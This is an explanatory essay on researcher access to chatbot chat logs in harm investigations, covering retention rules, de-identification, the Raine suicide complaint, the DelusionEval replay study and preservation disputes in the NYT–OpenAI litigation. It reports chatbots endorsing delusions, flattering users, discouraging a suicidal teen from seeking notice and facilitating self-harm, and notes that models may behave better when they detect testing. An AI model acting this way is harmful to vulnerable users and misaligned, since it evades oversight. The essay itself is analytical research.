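# Giving independent researchers access to chat logs when investigating harms to users

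## What chat logs contain, who holds them and why outsiders ask for them

A chat log is the record of a conversation between a user and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It contains the words of both sides and metadata such as the time, account, model version and settings. The companies that run chatbots keep these logs on their own servers so that users can return to old conversations and staff can improve the product and catch abuse.

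Logs have also become evidence, as families and users have blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions and acts of violence. In such an incident, meaning a specific alleged harm to a specific person or group in which a chatbot may have played a part, the log is often the only full account of what the chatbot told the person. It is also among the most private records anyone leaves behind. Academics, clinicians and public-interest groups investigating an incident therefore have to ask for conversations that the user probably never meant them to read.

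### What a log contains

The text on the screen is only part of it. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies of five chatbots and listed six kinds of information that a conversation generates:

- the user's prompts and the model's replies
- files and images that the user uploads
- voice recordings
- technical and account metadata, such as device, internet address, rough location and timestamps
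- "memory", the facts and inferred preferences that the system carries over into later conversations
- safety signals, such as the flags and scores that automated classifiers attach to a chat

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists even more data, including the model's "thinking steps" (the intermediate work a model does before it answers) and, on phones, call and message logs, contacts and screen content.

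Some of the data stored with a conversation can change how an investigator interprets it. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, so someone who tries the same prompt two months later may be testing a different system. If the chatbot has memory, a reply that seems unrelated to the conversation may draw on something the user confided weeks before. Safety flags show whether and when the company's automated systems detected a problem. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also includes refusals, error logs and the user's own actions, such as asking for a reply again or flagging it, in this data.

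Neither Christakis nor Google lists the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. These instructions may matter as much as anything the user typed, since a model told to be warm and keep the conversation going could well respond to despair differently from one told to suggest a crisis line. Because the system prompt may be left out of a list of chat data, an investigator should ask for it by name.

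Even a complete log leaves out the user's circumstances. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for help with an email about an unpaid bill. The user could be running a scam or dreading an awkward talk with an associate, and the text would look the same.

### Details that point to a person

Christakis uses an invented message to show how people confide in chatbots. The user has had headaches and nausea for three weeks, has hidden this from a wife who is already worried about her mother's diagnosis, and cannot afford a specialist until next month. The message contains no direct identifiers, which are details that single out a person on their own, such as a full name, email address or phone number. It does contain several indirect identifiers, including an illness, a family situation and a date, which may identify someone when combined. If the message also named a town and an employer,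 a colleague might recognise the writer.

De-identification means removing or replacing such details so that a record is harder to connect to a person. A useful replacement is a pseudonym that stays the same throughout. If every mention of the wife becomes "Person B", a reader can still follow her through months of conversation without learning her name. Re-identification means working out who a de-identified record is about. De-identification lowers that risk but does not guarantee anonymity, and a long, confiding conversation is probably about the hardest material to de-identify.

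Users also type many direct identifiers. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots described seeing real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

### Who can read the logs now

Users can read their own chat history, and more of them can now download it. In 2024, Nicholas found that ChatGPT offered a download but four rival chatbots did not. Google and Microsoft have export tools today. A user, or a family acting for one, can give the downloaded copy to researchers, which is known as data donation.

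Company staff and contractors read some of the conversations. All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to have people read them, but only Google warns users of this in the chatbot's interface. Hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations without usernames attached, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026).

Law enforcement and opponents in civil suits can also seek chat logs. International Business Times UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) describes how chats lack the legal privilege that covers talks with a lawyer. A growing number of Americans have had their chats made public in court, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). A company can also report a user to the police without being asked. OpenAI made over 200 referrals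 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

Outside researchers have had little access to chat logs. In 2024 Nicholas could find no major AI company that had publicly shared them with outside researchers. By August 2026 a few companies had private arrangements with researchers, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. It describes these arrangements as one-off, time-limited and open mainly to people with contacts inside the company. Researchers who get access this way have to trust that the data is accurate and complete, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering findings about the company that supplied it.

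### How long the companies keep them

Investigations usually start weeks or months after the event, so which logs still exist depends on each company's deletion rules. The table gives the consumer rules in the second half of 2026, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's notice and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Chatbot | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats | What stays longer |
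|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Permanent deletion within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified and cut loose from the account; anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Deletion, except of chats that human reviewers have read | 72 hours | Human-reviewed chats, up to three years |
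| Claude | No fixed limit; the user can delete at any time | Deletion from back-end storage within 30 days | No use for training | Flagged chats, up to two years; their safety scores, up to seven; chats sent with feedback, five |

Anthropic states how long it keeps Claude's temporary ("incognito") chats only in its rules for business products, which give a period of 30 days unless its systems flag the chat. Microsoft is moving Copilot from an older consumer app to a new app, released on 18 August 2026. It says the older app keeps conversations for 18 months by default, but its page on activity history for the new app gives no period.

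The exceptions matter more to an investigator than the defaults. If a user deletes a distressing ChatGPT conversation and dies a few days later, the family has less than a month before OpenAI is due to delete the text. A temporary Gemini chat is kept for only three days. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a file from it that the user saved separately in ChatGPT. Anthropic can keep a safety score for five years longer than the flagged conversation, so an investigator would be able to see that an automated system had reacted to something but not what it had reacted to.

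If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years, unless the user deletes the chats first. OpenAI likewise exempts chats from deletion if it has already separated them from the user's account. These copies might contain the conversation a family is looking for, but removing the link to the user to protect their privacy may also leave the company unable to find it.

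A court can override these timetables with a preservation order, which requires a company to keep records it would otherwise delete but doesn't give anyone permission to read them. A protective order sets out who may see evidence exchanged in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. When The New York Times sought a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its suit against OpenAI, the company told users that the newspaper would be legally bound not to make any of them public outside the court process.

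### Why outsiders ask

Nicholas made the case for access early, in a report for CDT. He complained that lawmakers were regulating chatbots without knowing how people used them. Testers could show that a model was capable of giving dangerous advice, but not how often users received it. Nicholas uses the definition of risk from NIST, the US standards agency, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Outsiders had no data to estimate either.

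He adds that fixes have drawbacks outsiders cannot see. After researchers found chatbots giving wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions. Without usage data, outsiders could not tell whether this prevented more wrong answers than useful ones. There are also harms that no expert would think to test for. When children began eating laundry detergent pods in a social media craze, the videos were public, so health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally bizarre, it would do so in private conversations.

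This argument is about populations, so it supports access to statistics or a sample of conversations more readily than access to everything one person wrote. The Center for Humane Technology's August 2026 account is more relevant to single incidents, because the missing data it describes are records of the same person over weeks and months. Its example is Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the court filings, Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to treat it as a confidant, and the chatbot mentioned suicide six times more often than he did. A reader of any one session would have missed most of that change. The Center advised the family's lawyers and is hardly neutral about the cause of the death. But the public knows about the pattern because the family looked for the data and then sued, so the Center's point about access holds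 whoever was at fault.

The Center explains why the substitutes for company logs are weak. Public collections of donated chats, such as WildChat, consist largely of conversations with obsolete models, and people who volunteer their transcripts may not resemble people who don't. Many researchers instead have one AI play the user and another reply, but they would need a large set of real logs to check whether the imitation is realistic. Leading models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

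### The objections

The most obvious objection to giving researchers chat logs is that users never agreed to it. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. In a British study, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. It is hard to argue that such people agreed to let outsiders read their chats when they clicked through the terms of service. Christakis cautions, however, that no large representative study has yet measured what users believe happens to their chats.

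Other people appear in logs too. The wife and her mother in the headache message did not consent to anything, and the user cannot consent for them. Voice conversations make this problem worse because a microphone may pick up other people in the room.

Companies have reason to refuse access because a competitor could use a large set of logs to train a similar model. Nicholas reports that researchers at Berkeley trained a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and reached about 90% of the performance of OpenAI's model for $300. This is much less of a concern with one person's log, which is useless for copying a product, although the system prompt and safety scores attached to it could still reveal how the company runs its service. Nicholas also says that companies fear embarrassment, which is a poor reason to withhold evidence of harm.

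Access might also deter people who need help. Christakis argues that users who are unsure about confidentiality hold back key details or avoid the most valuable uses, and Nicholas raises the same concern about sharing logs with researchers. That would be a serious loss for someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because telling a person feels impossible. Neither estimates the size of the effect, so it is unclear how much weight to give it.

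Strangers already read these conversations, as supporters of access can point out, but this is a weak defence because people who object to the company's own reviewers are unlikely to welcome more. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about this practice. The Center for Humane Technology holds that leaving the data in the companies' sole custody is riskier than giving researchers access, but it does not compare the two risks. The case for access seems strongest where a particular harm is alleged and the user or the family wants the log examined. The objections largely hold for bulk access to the chats of people who have made no complaint.

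### Two meanings of "secure enclave"

Most advocates of bulk access propose controls modeled on systems for sharing medical data. The Center for Humane Technology points to UK Biobank, where approved researchers study the health records of half a million volunteers, and to Sentinel, the US drug-safety system, where the records stay with hospitals and insurers and researchers receive only the answers to their queries.

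Proposals of this sort often mention a "secure enclave", which can mean two things. One is a secure research environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse data but take away only results that have been checked. The other is a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps data unreadable even to the machine's operator and can prove which program is running.

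A secure research environment limits what researchers can do with the data, but whoever runs the system can usually still see it. A hardware enclave prevents the operator from seeing the data, though by itself it doesn't stop an approved program from releasing too much. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, describes two consumer services that use hardware protection of this general kind: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Both protect a request while the server is answering it and are designed to keep nothing afterwards, so an investigator who came later would find no log on the server.

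## Deciding what the investigation must establish

An allegation that a chatbot harmed someone combines several claims, which must be checked against different records. A mother who blames ChatGPT for her son's delusions is saying that he wrote the messages, that the chatbot gave the replies she quotes, and that those replies made him worse. She could be right about the messages and the replies but wrong about their effect. An investigator can check some of these claims in a log with names and dates removed, and others only in the original log. Separating the claims before requesting records limits how much private material investigators have to read.

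### Six claims inside an allegation

| Claim | Records that would support it | Can it survive the removal of names, dates and places? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the account belonged to this person | Sign-up and payment details, login records, the person's own devices | No. Someone has to check the original records |
| Authenticity: the text is what the user and the chatbot wrote | The company's copy, an export from the account, copies on a device | No. De-identification alters the text, so the comparison has to come first |
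| Completeness: nothing relevant is missing | The full export, message order and times, records of deletion | Mostly, if the order of the messages and the gaps between them stay intact |
| System behaviour: the chatbot produced the quoted replies under a known model version and settings | Model version, system prompt, memory, settings | Usually, but dates can go only if the log gives the exact model version |
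| Contribution: the chatbot's conduct contributed to the outcome | The log, medical records, messages to other people, accounts from those who knew the user | Rarely. The investigator has to match the log to events in the person's life |
| Recurrence: the same conduct happens to others | Logs from many users, assessed in the same way | Yes, if each user keeps one pseudonym throughout |

Checking identity and authenticity conflicts most directly with privacy, but only one person needs to do it. A family could let someone it trusts compare the export with the account details and the company's copy, and give the other investigators a de-identified version. Those investigators would then have to take that person's word on both points. Completeness needs separate tests, because an authentic log can still be missing the relevant conversation.

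Dates are harder to handle than names when de-identifying a log. Moving every date by the same number of days hides when the events happened but preserves the intervals, so a reader can still see use rising over a month or a conversation running until four in the morning. But the reader can no longer match the dates to events outside the log, such as a hospital admission or a model update. An investigator who needs that match could ask someone with the original log to calculate the interval ("nine days after the update") and add it to the de-identified version.

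Places usually matter less, but if a chatbot gave a user in crisis a helpline number for another country, nobody could spot the mistake in a log with the user's location removed. Names can also matter when the chatbot has memory. Each person needs the same pseudonym in the stored memory and the conversation, or a reader won't realise that "Anna" in one is "Person B" in the other.

### One incident, a pattern or a rate

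Verifying a single incident means establishing the first five claims in the table, which requires deep access to one person's records, including some that identify the person. The user or the family can often agree to this. Other people's logs help little, except to show that the chatbot is known to behave in the alleged way.

To find a pattern across affected users, researchers need data on more people but less detail about each one. They need to follow each person over time, but they don't need to know who the person is. The Center for Humane Technology says it would help to have a way to track an anonymised user across sessions, information on how memory and tools affected the conversation, and a way to link transcripts to demographics, health scores or measures of loneliness. Linking transcripts to these data would help with the contribution claim, but it would also add indirect identifiers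 to a record that already contains many.

Estimating how common a harm is requires a representative sample of users or conversations. Logs from people who came forward can't give a rate, however many there are, because nobody knows how many other users had similar conversations and weren't harmed, or were harmed and didn't report it. Outsiders may not need to read any of the sampled conversations, since a company could in principle supply only statistics.

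Lawsuits can give investigators some reason to look for a pattern of harm, but they can't replace data on whether one exists. California's courts have grouped suits over the GPT-4o model into one proceeding because they raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the proceeding was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs. The grouping shows that the allegations are similar, but the court has not found that the alleged conduct took place.

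Counting suits can also mislead. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the state suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent observations of what ChatGPT does. To test the recurrence claim, an investigator would have to identify the users behind the suits and count each person once.

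### What the Raine complaint takes from the logs

Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices after his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI quotes the conversations at length, sometimes giving the time to the minute. Neither side seems to dispute that the logs are authentic or that Raine was the user. He had a paid subscription, the logs were on his own devices, and OpenAI's public reply refers to "his chats".

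The quotations are the best evidence of what the chatbot did. About two weeks before he died, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave the sign and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." A reader can see what is wrong with that reply without knowing Raine's name or the date.

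The complaint reports 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Chatbot replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline presumably counts as a mention, so some of the 1,275 may come from messages in which ChatGPT told Raine to get help. An investigator would have to sort the mentions by how ChatGPT was responding in each reply before drawing any conclusion from the ratio.

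According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the last photograph Raine uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

The complaint doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained these scores. It attributes them to real-time monitoring, but it also refers to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can use. Scores from OpenAI's records would show what its systems had detected while Raine was alive, but if someone ran the exported messages through the classifier after his death, the scores show only what it would have detected. OpenAI's safety records would show which happened, and the answer bears on whether the company could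 have intervened.

The complaint also relies on exact dates. It alleges that OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025, and that Raine's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Nobody could check this sequence if the dates in the logs were altered. Even with accurate dates, the sequence is weak evidence that the change affected Raine, because his crisis was deepening over the same months. The list is part of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the model itself may have changed on a different day. To establish the system-behaviour claim, an investigator would need the model version and system prompt that Raine's account was using before and after the change.

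### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI said it had supplied the context in its response and filed the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. A few weeks later, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

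The objection has some basis, even in the amended complaint. An early summary quotes one of ChatGPT's last answers about Raine's preparations but omits the words "but only under the right conditions", which appear in a longer quotation later in the document. In another exchange, the complaint replaces ChatGPT's reply with a bracketed note that it initially resisted and provided crisis resources. The fuller quotation is hardly reassuring, since ChatGPT still answered the question. But a reader of the excerpts can't judge how often or how hard ChatGPT tried to steer Raine towards help.

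Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's court filing, ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Like the family's count of mentions, this figure doesn't show what else the replies contained. The complaint describes a series of messages in which Raine said he was about to kill himself, and alleges that ChatGPT suggested reaching out for help each time and then continued the conversation. Both accounts could be accurate. To check, someone would have to read the complete log and record what came immediately before and after each referral.

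### Why a log cannot settle causation

The filing also says that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but a chat history cannot show that. OpenAI points out that Raine told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. The family's complaint also quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. Both sides therefore say he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but this leaves open whether ChatGPT increased the risk. A person who is already at risk might well be more easily influenced.

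The family has stronger evidence that ChatGPT influenced how Raine acted than that he would not have acted without it. The complaint alleges that he followed specific information from ChatGPT. If an act closely matches an earlier reply, the reply probably influenced it. But he might have found the same information elsewhere, or acted differently with the same result. The log cannot show how those months would have gone without the chatbot.

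OpenAI also argues that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", according to a Guardian report quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Read literally, this allows that using ChatGPT played a part in the death, which is in tension with the claim that ChatGPT didn't cause it. But it would be unfair to treat the wording as an admission, because defendants often plead alternative defences. The argument is mainly about who is responsible, and more data from the log wouldn't resolve it.

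Medical notes and interviews with family and friends might show whether Raine's condition changed after particular conversations, and his messages to other people might show whether he withdrew from them as he used ChatGPT more. All of this evidence is identifying, and much of it concerns people who never used the account. Investigators could use it to conclude that the chatbot probably contributed, giving their reasons and their level of confidence. A study comparing similar people who did and didn't use chatbots could show whether chatbots raise the risk on average, but it wouldn't settle what happened to Raine.

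An investigator also has to ask what caused each outcome separately, because the same log may support a finding about one and leave the other open. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the federal judge Richard Seeborg as writing that the question of what caused Adams' death is "not necessarily coextensive" with the question of what caused the suicide.

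### Replaying a conversation

Replay can help with the system-behaviour claim. An investigator gives a model a logged conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, has it write the next reply, and compares that reply with the one in the log. The investigator then repeats the test at the user's next message, keeping the logged replies in the conversation rather than the model's new ones. Otherwise the conversation would drift from the original, and the user's later messages would no longer make sense.

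In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this with the logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their use of chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, and replayed them to models from several companies. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked every reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing love for the user. In earlier tests, its judgements had matched those of the majority of human raters on about 80% of items. The score for each behaviour is the share of tested replies that show it.

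The table compares the original replies with new ones from two OpenAI models. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Share of replies that show the behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic, such as calling the user's ideas historic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
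| Relational, such as claiming a unique bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, although newer and larger models were not consistently safer across the study. The gap between the original logs and GPT-4o's replies in the replay matters more for someone investigating an incident. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies in the selected stretches, yet it behaved far less badly when given the same conversations again.

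The way the researchers chose the conversations partly explains the drop. Suppose a model gives a delusional reply to a certain message half the time. If researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so, all the original replies in their sample will be delusional but only about half of the new ones will be, even though the model is the same. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose stretches of conversation that showed harmful behaviour, and they say a drop was to be expected for this reason. The effect is probably smaller than in this example because they picked whole stretches instead of single replies.

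The researchers also replayed the conversations without ChatGPT's system prompts or memory. They used a November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o (a fixed version of the model), but users may have been talking to a different version. The logs had no record of the model for 26% of the original replies. The study can't separate the effects of these gaps from the effect of selecting the worst conversations. Replaying randomly chosen stretches of the same logs would help, because selection couldn't explain any difference that remained.

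Replaying only the last few messages of a conversation could also make a chatbot look safer than it was. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 an additional 350 earlier messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's own tests scored GPT-4o at 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when it received single prompts, but at 73.5% in conversations of several turns. Those conversations may have been harder tests in other ways too, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

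Privacy concerns favor using shorter excerpts. Moore and colleagues limited the main test to 20 messages partly because people could check excerpts of that length by hand for identifying details. They judged that they could not reliably de-identify the longer versions, and did not release them. De-identification may also have affected the results, because the software replaced names with fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles. These could look odd in a casual chat and suggest to a model that it was being tested.

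A replay of a single incident therefore has to be more exact than a study of averages. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one new reply is weak evidence. An investigator could ask the company to run the original snapshot many times, with the same system prompt, memory and settings, and report how often the disputed behaviour appears. Repeating the test without the memory, or with a different system prompt, would show whether that component made the behaviour more likely. If the behaviour appears often, the quoted reply becomes more believable, although a forger could have used the same model to write a convincing transcript. Failure to reproduce the behaviour counts against the quotation only if the company still has the original configuration and the investigator can confirm that the company used it in the test.

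## Stopping the records from being deleted

An investigator can replay a conversation only if the company still has the log and the original settings, and companies delete records on a schedule. Families, police, coroners and judges can all stop the deletion, but they have to act before it happens. The broadest of their tools also preserves the deleted chats of people unconnected to the incident.

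### The duty to preserve evidence

In the United States, anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it. This duty comes from case law and applies without a court order. A company usually meets it with a litigation hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion of the relevant records. The duty binds both sides, so parents who may sue should not wipe a child's phone or delete the child's ChatGPT account. Deleting the account starts a 30-day purge of its entire history.

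Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal judge can do about lost electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* lists three findings that the judge must make first: the party should have preserved the records, it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them through further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial). The penalty then depends on harm and intent, as an article in the journal *Judicature*, *Rule 37(e)* (2015), explains:

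- If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the company from using certain evidence or letting the jury hear about the deletion.
- If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it. The other side doesn't have to prove harm.

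This rule gives a grieving family limited protection because it doesn't apply to records lost before the duty to preserve them began. A company that purges a deleted chat on schedule, without knowing that the user has died, faces no penalty. The family could argue that a safety flag for suicidal intent should have led the company to expect a lawsuit, but a company that flags many such conversations could reply that very few of them lead to lawsuits.

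Under the federal rule on lost evidence, records also don't count as lost if they can be found elsewhere. If the text survives on the user's phone, the company may escape a penalty for deleting its own copy, although the phone won't contain the safety scores or the system prompt. The rule binds only the parties to a federal lawsuit, so it gives researchers no remedy. The GPT-4o suits grouped together in California's state courts follow state rules on lost evidence instead.

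A preservation order largely settles when the duty to keep records began and which records it covers. If the company violates the order, a judge can penalise it under Rule 37(b), whether the violation was careless or deliberate.

### The order of 13 May 2025

The main test of such an order for chat logs came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete.

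By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep the logs without an order. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) then directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. It applied only from then on, so it could not bring back anything OpenAI had already deleted.

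Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider and returned to a hypothetical user from the January hearing. This person finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If people like that delete more than others do, a sample of the remaining logs will understate the copying. The same problem could affect research on harm. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from a parent has a reason to delete the conversations that matter most, and researchers can't tell from a sample of retained chats how often that happens.

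OpenAI (2025) objected to the order in a June court filing, arguing that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the tens of billions of conversations it already kept. It also said that compliance would take months of engineering and override the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. The point about evidence was fair, but the publishers could hardly have tested their theory without OpenAI's help, because only OpenAI had the deleted chats. Wang had already invited both sides to suggest a way of checking whether the deleted and retained chats differed. The court later ordered sampling to check this, but the result is redacted in the public court papers.

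According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers of OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers build on its models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose conversations OpenAI never stores. If a student confided in ChatGPT through a university's Edu account, the order would therefore not have required OpenAI to keep the conversation.

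OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new chats lasted four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York filed their agreement on 9 October as the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI went back to deleting new chats on its normal schedule but agreed to keep those it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

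OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025. The range presumably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the weeks before the order had not yet been purged. If an incident happened in those months outside the excluded countries, a family's lawyer would have good reason to ask about the user's deleted chats, which may still exist unless someone has since released OpenAI from the agreement.

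### The dispute over continued deletion

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for how it had handled evidence. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The two sides had already been fighting over unpreserved logs in January, according to *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (Lidgett, 2026).

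The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), make these allegations about the logs:

- OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats, on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, and so made them unsearchable.
- It destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save.
- It destroyed virtually all of its API logs.
- It kept deleting after the order of 13 May 2025, and lost about 5% of the chats selected for a sample of 20 million that it later had to hand over.

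The publishers say that OpenAI considered how to comply with the preservation order, decided that it would be hard and took no steps. The court has made no finding on this, and much of the testimony behind it is redacted. The claim is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement, which the publishers negotiated themselves and which mentions "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". OpenAI may have preserved some chats and let others be deleted, which could still violate the order. Judge Wang has not cleared the company, and at a hearing in February 2026 referred to an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

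OpenAI could be in breach of the order if a chat was deleted before 26 September 2025. For later deletions, the publishers would have to rely mainly on the ordinary duty to preserve evidence, which the October agreement left in place.

Compressing chat logs doesn't delete them, but it may leave the company unable to find anything in them. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, declared in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort that had pulled individual records from the company's main offline storage. The publishers call his declarations false and say OpenAI had already searched tens of millions of chats for their articles. If Monaco was right, a family could secure a hold on a relative's archived chats and still wait a long time for anyone to find them.

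The publishers want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to treat it as established that the logs contain substantial copying of their work, and to make the company pay their costs. They base these requests on Rule 37(b) and both parts of Rule 37(e), and argue that OpenAI's statements about what it could search are evidence of intent.

OpenAI filed its opposition to the sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company calling the motion an "end run around proving their case" and defending the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent producing evidence. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI also argued that the publishers had based their request on routine practices and a mischaracterisation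 of events.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a chronology with entries up to 30 October, lists no ruling, though OpenAI might well leave a defeat out of its own account.

### Holding one person's account

A family can have the relevant records preserved without an order covering every user. Its lawyer can write to the company, identify the account and say that a claim is likely. The letter makes a lawsuit foreseeable, if it wasn't already, and the company must then keep those records.

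A company could freeze the user's account and still lose evidence stored elsewhere, so the letter should mention deleted and temporary chats that the company has not yet purged, as well as uploaded files, memory, safety flags and scores. It should also ask for the model version and system prompt in use on the relevant dates, since these are part of the company's systems rather than the user's account.

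OpenAI has shown that it can preserve the logs of selected accounts. Under the October 2025 agreement, it searched for accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, and promised to keep preserving those accounts' logs wherever the users were. Finding one account from an email address should be easier. But people can use ChatGPT without logging in, in which case the family may have no account to identify.

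A company can ignore a letter that researchers send on their own unless it has some other reason to expect a lawsuit, so it usually makes sense for the family to write first. Researchers can help by explaining which technical records to ask for.

### Police requests

Before anyone has decided to sue, police in the United States can use the Stored Communications Act to require a provider to keep its existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other legal authority to read them. They don't need a judge's approval to make this request, and they can renew it for another 90 days.

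Congress wrote the Act in 1986 for electronic messages and remote data storage. A chatbot company that stores a user's conversations and files arguably fits the Act's definition of a remote computing service, but the Act does not mention chatbots and a company could dispute this. Officers who see no sign of a crime in a suicide may have no reason to send a request. The family can ask them to send one anyway and tell them about any chatbot apps on the person's phone.

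### Notices for British coroners

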